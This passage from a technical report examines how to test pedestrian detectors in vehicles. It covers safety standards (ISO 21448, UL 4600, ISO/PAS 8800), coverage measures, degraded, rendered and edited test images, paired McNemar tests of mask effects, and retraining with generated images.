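ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car is broken, and it applies to emergency systems such as PAEB as well as to automated driving. It distinguishes an incomplete specification, such as one that leaves out an uncommon road sign, from a technical limitation, such as a sensor's short range. The specification was incomplete if engineers never listed reflective clothing, but if they listed it and glare still hid the wearer from the camera, the car had a technical limitation.

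The standard also sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Madala and Do explain that the aim is to reduce the number of hazardous situations, known and unknown, and increase the number known to be safe. According to Abrecht and colleagues, companies must show that the remaining risk from unknown situations is acceptable, and must monitor vehicles in use to check that estimate and find new risks. A company can use a target such as no hazardous behaviour during a given number of hours of driving, but the standard's definition doesn't specify how many.

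The 2022 edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is still the published one. According to the standard's catalogue entry, work on a draft of the next edition began in July 2026.

UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it does not apply to PAEB in an ordinary car. UL published the current, third edition in March 2023 (UL, 2023). Under the standard, a company must build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicle is acceptably safe. *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (Mobility Engineering Tech) explains that the requirements come with lists of "prompt elements", or points to consider. UL treats these lists as incomplete and expects companies to add to them. The standard's scope specifically includes the effects of incomplete or biased training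 and test data.

Under UL 4600, a company can exclude a difficult condition from the operational design domain, but it must then argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk. A company that excludes snow, for example, must still handle unforecast snow. The same reasoning would make it hard to exclude masked pedestrians from a city service, because the company cannot keep them off the street. However, when UL first published the standard, it stated that the standard sets no performance or pass/fail criteria for safety (UL, 2020).

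ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. Its requirements, as Hawkins summarises them, are the closest of the three to the coverage procedure. Companies must analyse their datasets for gaps that could make the system unsafe, specify how to prevent or reduce those gaps, and link each data requirement to a safety requirement. They must also allow for shortcomings that appear after release and give every test case pass/fail criteria. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) turns this guidance into a framework that covers data from collection and labelling through to maintenance.

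ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) does not settle how much data is enough. It states that the range of AI applications and the pace of change make detailed requirements impossible, and focuses instead on helping each project build its own safety argument. It is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard. In October 2026, ISO registered projects for two parts of a full standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*: Part 1 on definitions and concepts, and Part 2 on general requirements.

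### Measuring coverage inside the network

Some researchers have tried to avoid depending on a list by measuring how much of the network a test exercises. A neural network consists of many units, each of which computes a number from its inputs. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, which counts a unit as activated if its number exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image:

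neuron coverage = activated units ÷ all units

The idea resembles software testing, where engineers check that their tests run every line of a program. If a test leaves many units inactive, it may be missing some kinds of image. But high coverage does not mean that the test includes many kinds of people. A masked pedestrian may activate the same units as an unmasked one, but more weakly or in a different combination, so adding masked people to the test might not change the coverage figure. Engineers also cannot tell from an inactive unit what to photograph next.

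The evidence that neuron coverage, a count of the units a test set activates, helps find faults is weak. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated test images designed to raise coverage. Raising it led to fewer detected defects and less natural images. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, compared several coverage measures with measures of how varied the test images were. Across four datasets and five networks, one of the variety measures was much better than the coverage measures at indicating which test sets would reveal faults. Neither study tested pedestrian detectors, but together they give little reason to replace a list of appearances with neuron coverage.

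### What nobody thought to list

The main objection to coverage testing is that a list cannot include what nobody thought of. Abrecht and colleagues write that the arrival of electric scooters, for example, was not foreseen, that many detection datasets lack them, and that detectors would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. Counting older categories carefully would not have revealed this gap. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes ways to measure whether scenarios from driving data cover the relevant aspects of the operational design domain, but such a measure also depends on how engineers have described that domain.

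Most of the appearances that caused concern in pedestrian detection were already familiar. Masks were common in parts of East Asia before 2020, and researchers had published a large collection of masked faces in 2017. In 2019, Waymo described its work on Halloween costumes. Road workers had worn reflective strips for decades before IIHS tested them. Madala and Do use the term "unknown knowns" for things that people have the knowledge to recognise but overlook. Koopman and Fratrik defend their list on similar grounds. They call it almost certainly incomplete, but its main purpose is to prevent surprises from factors the industry already knows about.

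This is a good reply, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. In 2018, engineers also knew about umbrellas, beards, balloons and hundreds of other variations, and had no obvious reason to put masks first. Testing pairs of values instead of full combinations makes it easier to include attributes that may not matter. Adding a seventh attribute with two values to the example, such as whether the person has an open umbrella, doubles the full combinations from 576 to 1,152 but raises the pairs only from 133 to 169, which sixteen well-chosen cases can still cover. Finding and labelling enough people with umbrellas is harder than adding the attribute to the test plan.

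Listing a factor does not guarantee that a system will handle it either. Koopman and Fratrik's list, which predates the pandemic, includes people directing traffic and temporary changes such as construction zones. Both were involved in Waymo's recalls in 2026. Waymo's cars stopped for hand signals but might not stay stopped, so a test would have needed to vary finer details, such as how long the signal lasts and whether something briefly hides the officer.

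No published study appears to have measured how many later failures a coverage list would have caught. Researchers could measure this by fixing a list at a certain date, collecting failures discovered later, and asking independent reviewers whether the list included the relevant attributes. The reviewers would also need to check whether the values and combinations were detailed enough to reproduce each failure. Otherwise, a list with the entry "clothing" would get credit for catching failures caused by reflective strips even if the test contained only dark and light coats.

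## Testing with edited and synthetic pedestrians

A coverage list often includes appearances that a company has hardly photographed, such as masked people at dusk. Developers can cover some of them by degrading existing photographs, rendering whole street scenes, or editing one attribute of a real person. These methods cost less than new photography and let developers control exactly what changes, but a detector may respond differently to an edited or rendered image than to a real photograph.

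### Degrading real images

Adding blur, noise or haze to a labelled photograph leaves the people where they were, so the annotators' boxes still apply and the added effect must have caused any new miss. Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested several person detectors this way in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (2018). Real haze hides distant objects more than near ones, and the blur from an unfocused lens also depends on distance, so the researchers estimated distances from stereo images, taken by two cameras side by side, and adjusted both effects to match. In some cases, detection collapsed after changes that people could barely see.

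*Putting image manipulations in context* measures the damage by how many false alarms engineers would have to accept if they lowered the threshold far enough to keep finding a particular person. In the images it shows for one detector, MS-CNN, moderate blur or haze raised the necessary false alarm rate by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Engineers who had accepted one false alarm in 10,000 images would then have to accept between one in ten images and ten in every image. These images were the ones that changed most, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

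Developers can also alter training images to make a detector more robust. Neural networks tend to rely heavily on texture, which noise and bad weather easily disturb. In *Toward Robust Pedestrian Detection With Data Augmentation*, Cygert and Czyżewski (2020) used software to repaint each training photo in the style of a randomly chosen painting, then pasted a patch of the repainted version onto the original. The patch changes the textures but keeps the outlines, which should encourage the network to learn shapes.

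An ordinary Faster R-CNN detector trained on CityPersons had a log-average miss rate of 25.1% on daytime images from EuroCity Persons, and almost double that at night. A detector trained with repainted patches and patches of random noise had rates of 20.4% by day and 26.1% at night, so it did almost as well at night as the ordinary one did by day. It still missed some people in dark images and artificially corrupted ones.

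Accuracy on clear images was again a poor predictor of robustness. CSP, a newer detector than Faster R-CNN, had a lower miss rate on clear CityPersons images, at 12.4% compared with 17.9%. But when Cygert and Czyżewski trained both detectors on a mix of original and fully repainted photos and tested them on noisy images, CSP had the higher miss rate, at 83.2% compared with 76.1%.

More recent detectors have similar weaknesses. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), versions of YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR all steadily lost accuracy as everyday photos became more corrupted. The type of degradation also matters. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests detectors for aerial search and rescue, reports that three of them lost at most 11% of their recall (the share of people found) in rain but all of it in low light. According to *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous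 Vehicles* (2026), there is still no standard way to measure how well a detector performs as the weather worsens.

Adding haze to an image or darkening it changes the viewing conditions but not the person's appearance. It can still reveal differences between subgroups if engineers compare miss rates at each level of haze or darkness, because the detector is likely to miss first the people it barely detects in clear images. But darkening a daytime photo does not add headlights, so it cannot reproduce the glare from reflective strips.

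### Rendering people and streets

In a rendered scene, the software records where each person is and how much of them is hidden, so nobody has to label the images. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023), for example, uses 7,394 images from the CARLA simulator, with a record of each pedestrian's distance, visibility, size in pixels and 3D model. Records like these let researchers compare characters who are equally distant and visible.

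A detector will miss some rendered people because they are tiny, mostly hidden or the same colour as the wall behind them. *Validation of Pedestrian Detectors by Classification of Visual Detection Impairing Factors* (Hagn and Grau, 2022) presents a way to separate these misses from those that suggest a gap in the training data.

They described each rendered pedestrian with ten numbers. Four give the position and size of the bounding box, and the others are the distance from the camera, the number of visible pixels, the share of the body that is hidden, and three measures of colour contrast with the background. None directly describes clothing, pose, age or ethnicity.

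Hagn and Grau then tested a detector trained on rendered scenes with 17,012 rendered pedestrians and recorded which ones it found. They trained a second, much smaller network to predict these results from the ten numbers alone. Its F1 score was 0.93 on pedestrians held back from its training. F1 combines the share of its "detectable" predictions that were correct with the share of detectable people it identified, and a perfect score is 1.

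Hagn and Grau tested two detectors trained on real photographs, one from CityPersons and the other from EuroCity Persons. They ran the detectors on another 26,745 rendered pedestrians and looked for people whom the small network classified as detectable but the detector missed. To filter out occasional errors, they counted a character only if this happened in more than 10% of its appearances.

Of about 150 characters, 23 met this test for the CityPersons detector and 15 for the EuroCity Persons detector. Both detectors often missed a man in traditional Arabian clothing. They also had trouble with people sitting or kneeling, especially children, and with some unusual gestures, such as a woman waving. The CityPersons detector was more sensitive to non-European clothing and ethnicity overall. Its training images come mostly from Germany, while EuroCity Persons covers 12 countries.

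Some of these misses occurred because the detector and the rendering software placed the edges of a person's box differently. One woman was pulling a luggage trolley, which the rendering software included in her box. The CityPersons detector drew a tighter box around her body, so the overlap fell below 0.5 and the test counted her as missed. Hagn and Grau found other partial detections by looking for boxes with an overlap between 0.25 and 0.5. They interpret these as signs that the detector recognised the person but had not learned the pose.

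The method is good at finding appearances worth investigating, but Hagn and Grau's explanation for the misses is less certain. They infer that the training sets contain too few people who look like the missed characters. But the small network learned what is detectable from a detector trained on rendered images, while the detectors under test were trained only on photographs. Those detectors may have missed some characters because their clothes or skin looked artificial. The man in Arabian clothing also differs from most of the other characters in both dress and ethnicity, so his results don't show how much each contributed to the misses. Putting the same robe on several characters would help separate the two effects. Counting the people in the training photographs who resemble the missed characters, and retraining with more of them, would help test the explanation.

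Synthetic images can differ from real ones in camera effects and the placement of people, as well as in graphics quality. *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving* (Hagn, 2024) describes simulating camera effects such as noise and lens distortion, then tuning them to match real pictures. With these effects, a network trained on rendered images performed more than 7% better on real ones. In one rendered dataset, pedestrians stood only on sidewalks, and a network trained on it labelled the road beneath a pedestrian as sidewalk.

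### A paired test of masks

Editing real photographs avoids much of this gap because most of each picture stays real. It would also let researchers make the missing comparison between masked and unmasked pedestrians. They could add a digital mask to each person and leave everything else unchanged, as NIST did in its tests.

In a hypothetical example, researchers run a detector on photos of 2,000 different pedestrians facing the camera, then add masks to the photos and run it again at the same threshold. The detector misses 100 people in the original photos. In the edited photos, it misses 60 of the people it had found and finds 20 of the 100 it had missed.

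| | Found with mask | Missed with mask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found without mask | 1,840 | 60 | 1,900 |
| Missed without mask | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 1,860 | 140 | 2,000 |

The miss rate rises from 5% to 7%. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether chance could easily explain the rise. It uses only the people whose result changed:

statistic = (newly missed − newly found)² ÷ (newly missed + newly found) = (60 − 20)² ÷ 80 = 20

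The other 1,920 people don't help show whether masks make detection better or worse. If masks had no overall effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, so about 40 of the 80 would be new misses. Chance alone would produce a statistic above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and one of 20 or more about once in 130,000 tests. The result is very strong evidence of an effect, although the effect is modest. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points.

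Pairing isolates the effect of the mask because each person is compared with themselves, at the same distance and with the same pose, lighting and background. If researchers instead compared 2,000 masked people with 2,000 different, unmasked people and found the same two miss rates as in the paired test, the z-test used in the audits of age and skin tone would give z = 2.7. The difference would still be significant, but it might not be due to the masks, since the two groups could differ in other ways.

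The experiment should also report results by distance and mask colour. They would apply only to the detector and threshold tested.

### Unintended changes and editing artefacts

The paired test works only if the software adds a mask and changes nothing else. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026), researchers instructed an image editor to change a person's apparent race or gender but preserve the clothing, pose and background. A similar method could help test how skin tone affects pedestrian detection. But their instructions allowed the editor to change hairstyles and accessories if necessary, and those changes could also affect a detector.

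Editors can also make changes that nobody requested. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) reports that several editors lightened people's skin in 62% to 71% of edited portraits. The rate was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for White people. If an editor lightened skin while adding masks, a researcher could mistake the effect of the lighter skin for the effect of the mask, and the error would differ between groups.

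Software can catch some of these problems. The method in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) marks the region that should change, then compares the colours, edges and structure of the original and edited images. It accepts an edit only if the image changes enough inside the region and very little outside it.

Discarding failed edits can bias the sample. *LANCE* (2023), an early method for testing vision models with edited images, produced more usable images of swimming caps than of hockey pucks, possibly because its quality checks rejected more of the puck images. If a mask editor often fails on people in hoods or deep shadow, the remaining pairs will contain too few of them. Researchers should report how many edits they discarded from each subgroup.

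A more serious objection is that even a well-placed edit may leave traces that affect the detector, such as a sharp border, an unnaturally smooth surface or light from the wrong direction. The editing itself might then have caused the 60 new misses. *What Do They See?* (2026) tries to reduce this problem when removing objects from driving scenes by filling the space with realistic scenery instead of blur or a block of colour. A change in the driving model's output is then more likely to be due to the object's absence.

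Realistic edits may still leave traces that people can't see, so the mask experiment needs a control. Researchers could use the same editor on the same 2,000 people to replace a mask-sized patch of each person's coat with similar fabric. Suppose this edit produces 21 new misses and 19 new detections. McNemar's statistic is only 0.1, so editing in general can't explain the result for masks. If the coat edit instead produced 58 new misses and 20 new detections, the mask result would probably be an artefact of editing. Regenerating the uncovered lower face without adding a mask would be a closer control, because any traces would be in the same place as those from the mask edit.

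Neither control can show whether the artificial mask looks enough like a real one. Research on face recognition suggests that this may depend on the system being tested. *Masked Face Recognition* (2021) compares real and simulated masks using the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. The SphereFace system had a rate of 15.6% with real masks and 15.4% with simulated ones, so a test with simulated masks would have been accurate. VGGFace had a rate of 18.9% with real masks but only 7.7% with simulated ones, so the same test would have greatly underestimated its errors.

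Researchers should therefore repeat the test on a smaller set of real photographs, with volunteers standing in the same place with and without a mask. Damer, Boutros and colleagues made a similar comparison for face recognition in *Extended Evaluation of the Effect of Real and Simulated Masks* (2021). They collected photographs over three sessions and added simulated masks to compare with the real ones.

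With small samples, the choice of test can determine whether a result is statistically significant. Suppose a detector misses seven of 200 volunteers only when they wear a mask and one only when they don't. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) analyse a medical example with the same split in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. The standard test gives a probability of 0.034 that chance would produce a difference at least this large, while the exact version gives 0.070, above the usual limit of 0.05. The authors recommend the mid-p test, a compromise that gives 0.039 and never exceeded its intended rate of false positives in the 9,595 scenarios they examined. In the volunteer example, the miss rate is three points higher with masks. This is consistent with the two-point rise in the edited photos, but the estimate is too imprecise to confirm the size of that rise.

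### Generating training images for rare appearances

Once a test has found a weakness, developers can use similar software to create training images. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition*, Alonso, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tried this for attribute recognition, the task of describing a person another program has already located. They looked for attributes that were rare in the training images, had low test scores, or scored much lower in testing than in training.

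They then used Stable Diffusion 3, which generates images from text, to produce pedestrians with five of these attributes. A template varied the pose, background, viewpoint and clothing. The variety mattered because the generator tended to show bald people of colour in suits or gym clothes, and a network could have learned to treat those clothes as a sign of baldness. They also added blur and noise to make the images look like surveillance footage, and gave less weight in training to labels that the images might not match.

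The table shows F1 scores, as percentages, before and after adding five generated images for each real one. RAPv1, RAPv2 and RAPzs are related surveillance datasets, and the people in the RAPzs test set do not appear in its training images.

| Attribute | RAPv1 | RAPv2 | RAPzs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald head | 47.5 → 63.5 | 66.7 → 68.2 | 37.5 → 40.0 |
| Paper bag | 45.8 → 49.3 | 42.9 → 45.1 | 9.3 → 23.4 |
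| Under 16 | 75.8 → 76.2 | 70.1 → 72.1 | 59.0 → 56.4 |
| Suit | 69.3 → 66.3 | 65.8 → 63.2 | 66.7 → 68.3 |
| Short skirt | 68.6 → 63.5 | 62.5 → 56.6 | 51.3 → 48.3 |

The scores for baldness and paper bags improved on all three datasets, while those for short skirts fell on all three. For paper bags on RAPzs, the score reached 33.3 with three generated images per real one, then fell to 23.4 with five. Alonso and colleagues suggest that too many generated images can cause overfitting, meaning that the network learns details peculiar to its training images. They also chose the blur and weighting settings using baldness, which may help explain the large gain for baldness on RAPv1.

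Adding generated images for baldness, short skirts and under-16s together raised the overall score by only 0.3 to 0.4 points on each dataset. The results show that generated images can help with some rare attributes, but they don't show that these images would help a detector find more people.

Editing real photographs may work better than generating new ones. *BiasEdit* (2026) reports larger improvements in image classifiers from edited images than from generated ones, because text descriptions often fail to capture the subtler features of the original dataset. For pedestrian detection, developers could add reflective strips to people in their night images, though the edits would have to reproduce the strips' glare convincingly.

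Developers can sometimes improve a detector without new images. In work included in Hagn's dissertation, Hagn and Grau used the rendered pedestrians that a detector missed to decide which real training examples should count more. They compared the ten visual factors using the Mahalanobis distance. The resulting detector improved on the previous best CityPersons result by 1.88%. This approach can't help with an appearance that is absent from the training photographs.

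### Checking for harm elsewhere

Developers should test a repaired detector on real photographs. A network trained on generated images may learn to recognise traces the generator leaves, just as the network trained on blurred faces may have learned to recognise blur. If the test images came from the same generator, the repair could appear to work but still fail with real pedestrians.

They can run the old and new detectors on the same photographs and compare the results for each subgroup. McNemar's test suits this comparison too, and *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing medical AI, describes using it for two classifiers tested on the same data. Suppose a repaired detector is tested on 1,000 masked people and 5,000 others, again with invented numbers:

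| | Newly found | Newly missed | Change in misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked people | 70 | 10 | −60 |
| Others | 40 | 90 | +50 |
| Everyone | 110 | 100 | −10 |

The repaired detector has a slightly lower overall miss rate than the old one, but its miss rate for people without masks is one percentage point higher. That increase is very unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar's statistic is about 19). If masked people are much rarer on the street than in this test, the repaired detector will miss more people overall than the old one would.

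Retraining can also raise confidence scores for both people and background objects, so developers should compare the two detectors at thresholds that give the same number of false alarms per image.

Before the test, testers need to decide how large an increase in misses they would accept for each subgroup and include enough people in each to rule out a larger increase.
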